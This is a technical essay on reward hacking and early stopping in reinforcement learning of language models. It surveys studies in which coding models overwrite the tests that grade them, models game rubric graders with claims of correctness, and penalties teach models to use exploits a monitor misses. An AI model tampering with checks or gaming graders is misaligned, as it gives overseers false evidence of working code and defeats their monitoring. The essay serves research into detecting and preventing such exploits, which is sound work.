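Early stopping limits how far a model exploits a flaw in the grader, but the grader still rewards the exploit. In the clinical experiments, a stronger KL penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning. Changing how the grader added up the criteria worked better. The experimenters kept the wording but grouped the criteria and gave credit only when a response met a whole group, which recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's credit if the response had a fault such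 as delaying urgent care, raised the doctors' score to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The doctors' score was still well below the untrained model's, so a developer who cared only about that score should not have trained on either reward.

When length really is what the grader over-rewards, correcting the reward can remove the bias with little loss of quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes ordinary training against a length-biased reward model, in which chat quality improved while the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Stopping early would have limited both the improvement and the growth in length. Rescaling the reward to account for length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

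Developers can't always find a grader's bias in advance. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a large reasoning model, describes attempts to remove length bias from the grader before training. The bias often came back once the model was optimizing against the grader, so the developers watched for growing response length during training and recalibrated the grader whenever the model began to exploit it. A developer might use the same warning sign for early stopping, but here training continued with a corrected reward.

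The starting model also matters. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two models trained with rubric rewards on science questions. One had first learned to imitate a teacher's answers written to satisfy the rubric. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of its answers for language such as claims to be correct or to meet the requirements. When the grader was told to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other model had first learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. After the same number of steps, the search flagged under 2% of its answers, and the new grading instruction barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889.

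## A coding model that tampers with its tests from the first training step

Developers often train coding models by running each program the model writes against a set of automatic tests. The proxy is passing the tests, and the goal is code that works. A model that can edit the tests can get full marks for a program that does nothing useful. The tests can therefore fail more completely than a grader that over-rewards friendly wording, which still gives most of its marks for the rest of the answer. If the model can edit the tests from the first training step, there may be no early point at which stopping is safe.

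### Three phases of tampering

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately made the tests editable. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the test function but were not prompted to. At each of 200 training steps, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 16 problems. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, then made programs more likely if they scored above the average for their problem and less likely if below.

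From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of their programs. Most of these rewrites didn't earn the reward, because they contained real checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they again rewrote tests, this time so that the tests passed regardless of the code, and this tampering dominated the rest of training. Both models went through these phases in all five runs.

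Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the model may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write a few tests alongside their code, and models trained on that code do the same. A model trying to cheat would be unlikely to write tests that could fail. The early rewrites may have been a harmless habit that happened to overwrite the real tests and gave training a behavior to reinforce.

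Wu and Tang think that tampering came back because honest solutions earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to tampering. They then capped the number of correct programs that could count towards each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. With lower caps, both models went back to tampering sooner.

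The reward explains why. If the code compiles, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s on average, where s is the chance of solving the problem. A rewrite that works with probability h earns 0.5 + 3h, so the advantage of tampering is 3(h − s). The early rewrites hardly ever worked, so honest attempts earned more and the models went back to them. Once a rewrite works every time, the advantage is 3(1 − s), which is 2.85 for a model that solves 5% of its problems and 0.6 for one that solves 80%. The advantage is smaller on easier problems but remains unless the model solves every problem, so Phi-4-mini may have stayed honest partly because it never found a working rewrite.

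### What an early stop would have saved

After training, Wu and Tang measured how often each model tampered with its tests when it could, and how many new LeetCode problems it solved when tampering was impossible.

| Model | Tests during training | Tampering rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | open to editing | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | open to editing | 78.9% | 1.9% |
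| Llama-3.2-3B | closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The loss was smaller on problems less like those in training. On HumanEval, another coding benchmark, Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% after training with open tests and 68.2% after training with closed ones.

A developer who stopped at step 5 would have had something close to the original model, since the learning rate was still warming up. The model would still have rewritten tests often, to little effect. Stopping at step 20 would have been the best of the three choices. Most attempts were honest by then, and Phi-4-mini would probably have ended up between the 1.2% of the finished run and the 15.2% of the run with closed tests. It would probably have been well short of 15.2%, because solve rates were still low and the model had done only a tenth of the training. By step 40, successful tampering had been spreading for about 15 steps, and the model was losing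 what little honest skill it had gained.

So there was only a short window for early stopping, and the model had learned little worth keeping by then. The window would also have been easy to miss, because a developer who watched only the reward would have seen a disappointing start followed by an apparent breakthrough.

The window for early stopping existed because the first rewrites of the tests were clumsy. If a model's first rewrites work, tampering has the advantage from the first step and the model doesn't retreat from it. Both of these models date from late 2024, and stronger ones would probably need less practice to tamper successfully. Wu and Tang also trained the newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which tampered on 79% and 75% of problems by the end of training.

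### Why an available exploit spreads fast

Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.2. An exploit that starts in a share p of attempts then reaches half of them after

log((1 − p)/p) / log 1.2

updates. That is about 38 updates from 0.1%, 25 from 1% and 12 from 10%. Going from 10% to 90% takes 24. Making an exploit ten times rarer at the start therefore delays it by only about 13 updates. The early growth is also hard to see. At 1%, an update adds 0.2 percentage points to the exploit's share, while at 50% the same factor adds 4.5 points.

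The exploit's odds grow by the same factor at each update if the update multiplies every program's probability by an amount that depends only on its reward, and if the exploit's lead in reward and the size of the updates don't change. With plain policy gradients, the odds grow more slowly while the exploit is rare, because a model can learn from an exploit only when it samples one. Let p be the exploit's probability, θ the log of its odds, and Δ its lead in reward. The slope of expected reward with respect to θ is Δp(1 − p), so each update raises θ in proportion to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. If the step size makes the odds grow by 20% per update when p is 50%, they grow by only 0.7% per update when p is 1%.

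| Starting share | Updates to reach half, constant factor | Updates to reach half, plain policy gradient | KL cost of half (nats) | KL cost of all (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 19 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 25 | 150 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 1,400 | 2.8 | 6.9 |

GRPO falls between the two. It takes the difference between each program's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. A single success among 16 programs gets a weight of almost 4, compared with 1 when half of them succeed. But a group with no exploit in it doesn't push the model towards the exploit.

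A real network also shares its parameters across problems, which the table leaves out. Tampering works the same way on every problem, so a success on one makes it more likely on all the others. Solving one problem correctly raises the chance of solving the next by much less. This is probably the main reason tampering increased faster than honest solving, since a correct program and a successful rewrite earned the same reward.

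The factor of 1.2 is an illustration. In Wang and colleagues' runs with planted biases, the factor works out to about 1.10 per step for certain words in health answers and about 1.004 per step for the three-part format.

As with a learned reward model, a small KL limit doesn't keep an exploit out. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence needed to shift to a behaviour with starting probability p. Moving to it entirely takes log(1/p) nats, and getting halfway takes much less. Tightening the limit isn't a good solution, because the divergence needed depends on how rare the behaviour was at the start, not on whether it is honest. A limit tight enough to exclude an exploit that starts at 1% also stops the model from reliably giving a correct solution that starts at 1%.

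Wu and Tang used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. At that weight, raising the tampering rate from 1% to 100% lowers the reward by about 0.005, which is negligible next to the 3 points for passing the tests.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

The growth picture treats training as selection among behaviours that a model already shows. Two recent pieces of research have made this idea more exact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. On this approach, the growth factor should be measured in each run rather than assumed to be 1.2 or constant.

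Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for the change. Let s be how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two over the model's outputs. Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, such as tampering, the formula means that each update multiplies the odds by the average ω of the outputs with the trait divided by the average ω of the rest. The factor of 1.2 is this ratio. The formula is true by definition for any update that only reweights existing outputs, so it supports the bookkeeping behind the growth calculation but not the constant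 factor.

To test the formula on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a user's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of questions. The running total of the covariances closely matched the measured change. Agreeing with the user was not itself rewarded, but it went along with correct answers and grew with them.

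The formula also implies that selection can't amplify a trait that no output shows, which matters for early stopping. But an extremely rare trait can still take over. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reports that a planted behaviour succeeded 0 to 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 40 to 98% of the time afterwards, because it earned more reward. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point affects later training, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model.

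### Manipulation or an adversary?

Tampering most directly fits the causal kind of Goodhart failure, in the version where the optimizer changes the measure itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. It isn't extremal, because a disabled test was as worthless at step 1 as at step 200. The tests stopped working because the model broke them, not because optimization carried it into a region where they no longer worked.

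This failure could also be called adversarial, with the developer as the regulator and the model as the agent who games the measure, if the model had a goal of its own. The experiment gives no reason to assume such a goal, because the reward for successful tampering is enough to explain why tampering spread.

Wu and Tang examined the models' activations for signs of more deliberate behavior. For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deceiving, and knowing that one is being tested), they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept. They found the direction in the activations that separated the two sentences in each pair, and scored every program along it. A random tampering program had a higher shortcut score than a random honest one 97% of the time. For control concepts such as verbosity, the figure was 51 to 57%, barely better than chance. Deception and awareness of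 testing tracked tampering much less closely than shortcuts did. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

This is decent evidence for the causal reading in models of this size, though slightly weaker than it looks, because some of the shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is very close to what the models were doing. The adversarial label would fit a model that tampered to serve a goal it already had. Such a model could choose when to tamper, so the developer could infer less from seeing no tampering early in training.

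### Exploits that a short run never samples

The best reply on behalf of early stopping is that training can't reinforce what it never samples. If an exploit appears with probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 256 attempts per step, as in Wu and Tang's runs, the chances are as follows.

| Starting probability | 5 steps (1,280 attempts) | 20 steps (5,120) | 200 steps (51,200) |
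|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts has far fewer chances to turn up if training stops after 20 steps instead of 200. Even after it appears once, it has to keep appearing before it can spread. Early stopping therefore offers some protection against rare exploits, even if nobody knows what they are.

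Early stopping does not prevent common exploits. An exploit that appears in 1% of attempts at the start of training has a 92% chance of appearing in the first step. The number of attempts matters more than the number of steps, so the protection lasts for fewer steps when batches are larger. A run too short to find rare exploits may also be too short to learn much else. Wu and Tang's models were still solving few problems at step 20.

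The starting probability can also rise before the exploit has earned any reward. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly helped the models find rewrites that worked, by teaching them what a passing program looks like. If that is right, a developer's estimate of the exploit's odds based on the untrained model would have been too low.

Checking a sample of attempts gives limited reassurance for a similar reason. If a developer reads 1,280 attempts and finds no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23% (at 95% confidence). With a constant factor of 1.2, an exploit at that rate would reach half of all attempts in about 33 updates, though the time varies between runs.

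### Removing the exploit or its reward

The obvious remedy is to repair the tests, though developers can only fix flaws that someone has found. Blocking access to the tests during training worked better than anything else Wu and Tang tried. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems, and it tampered only 2.5% of the time even when they restored access afterwards. They acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than intervening in its internal representations. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports a renewed effort to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, but adds that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

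Easier problems reduce tampering's advantage over honest work, so they help even if nobody has found the loophole. But the problems have to be easy for the particular model, as Llama's relapse shows, and tampering's advantage grows again when the developer goes back to hard problems.

Another option is to reduce the reward for attempts that look like exploits, as Wu and Tang did with their shortcut score. The better version of their method cut Phi-4-mini's tampering from 99.9% to 24.9% of problems and raised its solve rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. This is a large improvement, but the model still tampers often.

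More generally, penalties can teach a model to use whichever exploits the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic game. The model had to return both a solution and the tests for it, which left several ways to cheat. Exploits appeared in 4.7% of attempts at the start, and 2.0% were of the type that the monitor could detect. Without any intervention, that type grew to a majority of attempts. With a penalty, the detectable type disappeared, but the model used a different exploit in about 26% of attempts, which a developer relying on the monitor would have missed.

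Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and controls where in the network the model learns the exploit. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard.
2. When the monitor flags an attempt as an exploit, the resulting update changes only the set to discard, at double strength.
3. Every other attempt updates both sets.
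4. Alongside this, the model practises with only the set to keep switched on, on separate coding problems that don't allow exploits.
5. After training, the developer deletes the set to discard.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, exploits of all types fell to nearly zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both sets, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so most of the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

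Exploits that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in these runs. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward from one exploit gains little from finding another. This approach is nearly the opposite of early stopping, because the developer lets the exploit spread and relies on being able to remove it later.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in their blog post about GRAFT, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that they tested the method only on small models and simple monitors. It often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did. Some useful skill can end up in the parameters that the developer deletes, and deleting them may not remove exploits that differ too much from the ones the monitor flagged. GRAFT can also fail if every training attempt comes to use the exploit, because no honest attempts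 are left to learn from.

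## Measuring when exploits take over, and whether one can stop in time

Developers who know of a loophole they can't close might still train for a while and stop before exploits take over. To do that, they have to predict the takeover or notice it early enough. *SimHack* (October 2026) tries to predict it using data from 325 training runs.

The SimHack team trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems and left one of two loopholes open in each run. In most runs, the model could write the function that tested its own program. In the other 20 runs, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the problem. The team used 33 training recipes that varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one, the learning rate and the KL penalty. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of all attempts are exploits.

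A model saved at this onset already cheats about half the time, so a developer who wants an honest model has to stop training well before then. The team's count of cheating also includes tampering that earned nothing and working programs that came with harmful tests, so onset doesn't precisely measure lost performance.

The onset of exploits depends on the training recipe as well as their starting rate. More attempts per problem made onset earlier, probably because the model found rare exploits sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to a fairly early onset, perhaps because it left the hard problems, where few honest solutions compete with exploits, until late in training. Onset varied even between runs of the same recipe, so the team set out to predict a range of onsets for each recipe.

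### Simulating a run before training

The simulator ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an attempt is correct, an exploit or neither. A simulated run works as follows:

1. The team samples the untrained model on every problem, 1,024 times each for the main loophole, to estimate the starting probabilities.
2. At each training step, the simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws the outcome of each attempt at random.
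3. It compares each outcome's reward with the average for that problem, as GRPO does.
4. It uses these comparisons to update the odds of correct solutions and exploits on every problem, including problems outside the current batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and records the onset.

Let Δ be how far training has moved the log-odds of an exploit on some problem. Apart from some smoothing, the update in step 4 is

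Δ ← Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. A amplifies or shrinks the change so far, while b adds a fresh push. Through b, a successful exploit on one problem can make exploits likelier on all the others.

The team estimated the strengths of these influences from ten real runs of the smaller model under a single recipe. They used these estimates to predict onset for eight recipes on the larger model, with 100 simulated runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85. For comparison, the team ran each recipe ten times and predicted five of the runs from the other five, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

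It may seem odd that a simulation could beat real runs of the very recipe in question. But real onsets vary so much that the median of five runs is a poor guide. When the problems most prone to exploits came last, the medians of two sets of five runs differed by 45% on average. With easy problems first, they differed by 9%. (One recipe, with a low learning rate, had no error by either method, probably because no run reached onset and the team recorded all of them at the final step. Without it, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.)

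A developer who relies on early stopping wants nearly every run to stop in time, so early onsets matter more than the typical one. The team therefore also predicted the step by which 20% of runs reach onset. On a score that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, the simulator's average penalty was 7.9%, close to the 8.3% for five real runs. The simulator used less compute, though. Its ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while five runs of the larger model take about 245, at about 49 each.

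The simulator seems more useful for choosing a training recipe than for deciding when to stop. The team designed several new orderings of the training problems, used the simulator to pick four, and then trained on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Onset is the point where exploits make up half of all attempts, so some exploits could still occur during the longer training that the paper's abstract describes as "without hacking". The rate of correct programs without exploits, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, a modest gain given that the time before onset nearly doubled.

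### Onset steps in real runs

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports how many steps an exploit needed in a set of small, cheap runs. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. Only that word changed between runs. The last column below gives the average factor by which the word's odds must have grown per step.

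| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach half | Growth in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1.25 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.26 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 1.13 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 1.14 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 1.07 |

The growth factor is fairly constant for the more common words and smaller for the rare ones. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" at first appeared only about once every five steps, so most early steps gave the model no chance to learn from it. By step 100, it still appeared in 47.7% of stories.

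The starting rate predicts onset well here, which seems to contradict *SimHack*, but these runs share a model, a task and a recipe, so little besides the starting rate could change the onset. The lowest rates are also hard to measure. They are consistent with one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, which is too few to rank the words reliably in advance.

The onset changed with the task in another set of Prime Intellect's runs, where the model wrote short texts under a list of constraints and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When it scored on the visible task only by meeting every constraint, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the texts by step 38. With seven constraints and partial credit for each, that took until step 77. The exploit seems to spread fastest when the model can't make progress on the visible task, as with the coding models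 that went back to tampering on hard problems. Once "silver" began to spread, it went from almost none of the texts to half of them in about 20 steps.

A starting rate near zero is also not enough to predict whether a model will learn an exploit during training. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles as two code files, one with the puzzle and one with the test, and let them edit both. Qwen2.5-7B never learned the exploit when they trained it directly with reinforcement learning. They then had it imitate about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% cheated. It still hardly ever cheated after that, but it learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.

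Published onsets are hard to compare because studies use different thresholds. The planted biases in rubric graders took 68 to 478 steps to pass a threshold well below half. Developers can't use any of these figures to set a safe number of steps for a new run.

### What an average curve hides

Researchers often plot the mean of several runs, which can make sudden collapses look gradual. Suppose that in each of ten runs the share of problems solved rises by half a percentage point per step, then drops to zero when an exploit takes over. The exploits take over at steps 55, 65, 75 and so on up to 145.

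| Step | Runs not yet collapsed | Their true return | Mean of all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 70 | 8 | 35% | 28% |
| 80 | 7 | 40% | 28% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 120 | 3 | 60% | 18% |
| 140 | 1 | 70% | 7% |
| 150 | 0 | – | 0% |

When the mean true return of the ten runs is plotted every ten steps, it rises and falls smoothly, peaking near step 75, although no single run declines gradually. Stopping every run at step 70 would suit none of them, because two have already collapsed and the other eight would have kept improving, one for about 70 more steps. The average true return at step 70 is 28%.

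If the developer instead measures true return in each run every ten steps and keeps the last copy from before its collapse, the average is 47.5%. A sudden collapse makes a stopping step chosen in advance nearly useless, but early stopping can still work if someone measures the goal and saves copies along the way, because the collapse is then easy to spot afterwards.

Smoothing a single run has a similar effect. A rolling average over 20 steps makes a one-step collapse look like a 20-step decline. Khalifa and colleagues plot exploit rates as rolling averages, so some of the takeovers may have been more abrupt than they look.

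### Shapes that true return takes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task (2026)* points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't force any particular curve. A grader that adds the same five points to every answer is wrong about all of them but still ranks them correctly, so optimizing its score does no harm. In actual training runs, researchers have seen at least the following patterns:

- True return rises and then falls smoothly, as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.
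- True return keeps rising. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly never learned the exploit and got better at the puzzles, so stopping early would only have cost them skill.
- True return rises for a long time and then collapses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* rewards a model when an evaluator answers questions about its solution favourably. Accuracy improved, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept climbing. Giving the evaluator the true answer for as few as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.
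- True return never rises. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents (2026)*, which adapts a set of simple grid games for language models, training raised the visible reward but left hidden safety performance flat or made it worse.
- Exploits fade and then come back, as in the coding runs of Wu and Tang.

If someone can measure true return, a rule that stops training after a clear drop works when return falls smoothly or collapses late, and it does little harm when return keeps rising. It gains nothing when return never rises. When exploits fade and come back, a developer who watches only the exploit rate could mistake the lull for success and keep training.

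### A warning before the exploits appear

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a sign that appears before exploits do. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, with an incomplete set of tests that a program could exploit in three ways. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything.

At each checkpoint, the model answered three questions about a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones: whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning signal, called PRIME, is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

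The signal crossed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained cheating, defined as exploits in at least 25% of attempts at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164. The signal also added predictive information beyond the current exploit rate. Among checkpoints where under 5% of attempts were exploits, the exploit rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low signal and 37% for those with a high signal.

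This alarm, though, would have come too late to use as a stopping rule. The pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and eventually fell to 12%. Before outright cheating took over, the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones, while the signal was still below its threshold. Onset as SimHack defines it would have come even later, since exploits made up only about 40% of attempts at step 180.

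The 40-step warning is also uncertain. The two steps it is measured between come from curves averaged over runs, so a single run could give much less warning. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, but a developer would have to choose a threshold before seeing how the run turned out. Measuring the three abilities from the model's internal activations instead of its answers added only 4 to 7 steps of warning.

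The method also needs the full tests and some examples of known exploits to build its fixed set of programs. A developer who has the full tests could instead run them on a sample of the model's current programs and see directly when true performance peaks. The method is more useful when checking true performance takes a lot of work, because someone has to label the fixed set only once.

The same experiments suggest that stopping late is hard to repair. Beigi and colleagues continued training one copy of the model from step 180, with the full tests as its reward. Exploits fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the signal hardly moved. When they brought back the flawed tests, exploits returned to 25% of attempts in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who has trained too long is probably better off going back to an earlier copy than correcting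 the latest one.

Before any exploits appeared, the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model was to use each one. Early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend showed which types of exploit would eventually emerge. The trend could help a developer decide which loopholes to close, but such estimates are a poor basis for a rule that stops training at a given exploit rate.

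### Stopping after two bad evaluations

A simpler approach is to measure performance at intervals and stop when it drops. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that automates this on shared computing clusters. When a run's evaluation score drops twice in a row, the rule ends the run, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

These results all come from simulation, and the rise and fall is built into the simulated curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, performance peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declines. In the rest, it improves until the end, apart from noise. The results therefore show how well the rule finds a peak when there is one, but not how often real runs have one.

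How much computing the rule saved depended heavily on how often it checked:

| Time between evaluations (share of training) | Computing saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

For example, suppose a run peaks 65% of the way through. With evaluations every 5%, the first drop shows up at 70% and the second at 75%, so the rule stops the run with a quarter of it left. With evaluations every 30%, the scores come at 30%, 60% and 90%. Only one of them is after the peak, so there is no second drop to trigger the rule.

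The 24% saving looks too high, however, because stopping every exploiting run exactly at its peak would save about 35% of the computing in 60% of the runs, or 21% overall. A rule that saves more is probably stopping some runs too early, most likely healthy ones whose scores happened to dip twice in a row. Evaluating three times as often makes two such dips more likely to occur by chance.

With evaluations every 15%, about 98% of the runs that the rule stopped were exploiting, and it caught 99% of the exploiting runs. A competing rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38%, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too. With noisier evaluations, where the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.12, the first rule missed 30% of the exploiting runs, and 19% of its stops were mistakes. For comparison, the built-in declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30.

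Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training. Such a test should include runs that dip before they improve, because the rule would stop those runs during the dip.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

However a training run ends, someone has to decide which checkpoint to keep, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest evaluation score. This is best-of-n selection with checkpoints as the candidates, so the selected checkpoint's score again tends to overestimate its quality.

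Suppose ten checkpoints all solve exactly half of a large pool of problems, and a developer scores each on 36 of them. The standard error of each score is 8.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring checkpoint will appear, on average, about 13 points better than it is. With 500 problems, the overestimate falls to about 3 points. Checkpoints are usually tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

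Noise can also make a developer replace a good checkpoint with a worse one. If a later checkpoint is truly worse by one standard error of the comparison, it will score higher 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured change will be too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average, according to a formula from Hu and Tang.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the overestimate in 75 runs that trained models to imitate worked answers. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

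In a separate analysis of 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using about 300 questions instead of 32. This made the chosen checkpoints 0.32 points more accurate, but still not clearly better than the final ones. Choosing by validation loss, the usual signal for early stopping, did worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

These runs had no exploit, so there was little to gain by returning to an earlier checkpoint. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the pass rate fell from 49% to 12%, a few hundred test problems would easily show that an earlier checkpoint was better. They would be much less reliable for choosing between steps 95 and 105, but that choice matters much less.

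The overestimate matters more when researchers report results. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind (2026)* compares several reinforcement learning methods and finds that picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, instead of using one checkpoint at a fixed step, adds 1.7 to 2.0 points to the average score. Picking a single best checkpoint for all the benchmarks gives about half a point less. Some of the gain may come from stopping at a better time, and some of it is luck. To separate the two, a developer can choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and compare it with the final checkpoint on another.

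## People and agents who adapt to the measure

An adversary in the strict sense has its own goal and knows the measure, whereas the coding models that tampered with their tests needed no goal of their own. Early stopping is harder to use against an adversary because it can act before optimization starts or wait until the measuring is over.

### What mild selection gives away

Suppose a city scores bids from suppliers. The score U is the bid's quality V plus a scoring error X. A broker who wants a high commission, W, decides which bids reach the city, and first selects those with a high W times X. This is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial model, which they name after Campbell's law, the observation that a number used for social decisions attracts attempts to corrupt it.

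Let V, X and W be independent standard normal variables, each with mean zero. The broker forwards a bid to the city only if W and X have the same sign. The city therefore sees overrated bids with above-average commissions and underrated bids with below-average ones. The commission averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, in the first group and −0.80 in the second. The two groups are equally large, so the broker has gained nothing yet.

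The city's selection then favors overrated bids. In this model, a bid's chance of being overrated equals its percentile by score, so a bid at the 70th percentile is overrated 70% of the time. If the city keeps the higher-scoring half of the bids, three-quarters of them are overrated, and the average commission is 0.75 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40. If it keeps the top share q, the average is 0.80 × (1 − q).

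| Bids the city keeps | Average commission | Average quality | Quality minus twice the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| best half | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| best tenth | 0.72 | 1.24 | −0.20 |
| best 1% | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.30 |

When the city discards only the worse half, the broker already gets half of what they could get under the hardest selection. A broker who insisted on a large product of W and X would gain even more from the same mild selection.

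The broker's rule ignores quality, so average quality is the same as it would be without a broker. The city loses only if it also cares about the commission. The last column shows the result if each unit of commission reduces the value to the city by two units. The city then does worse by keeping the better half of the bids than by choosing at random, and it does better than random only if it keeps fewer than about 4% of them. Stopping partway as a precaution would therefore give the city one of its worst results.

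Halving the scoring errors would reduce the broker's commission from 0.40 to 0.24 when the city keeps the better half. The commission would still approach 0.80 as the city selected more strictly.

### The cobra effect

The broker already wanted commissions before the city started scoring bids. In a cobra effect, by contrast, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward, which adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. The agent then tries to raise the measure through something the regulator overlooked or assumed would stay constant, which in the cobra story is breeding snakes.

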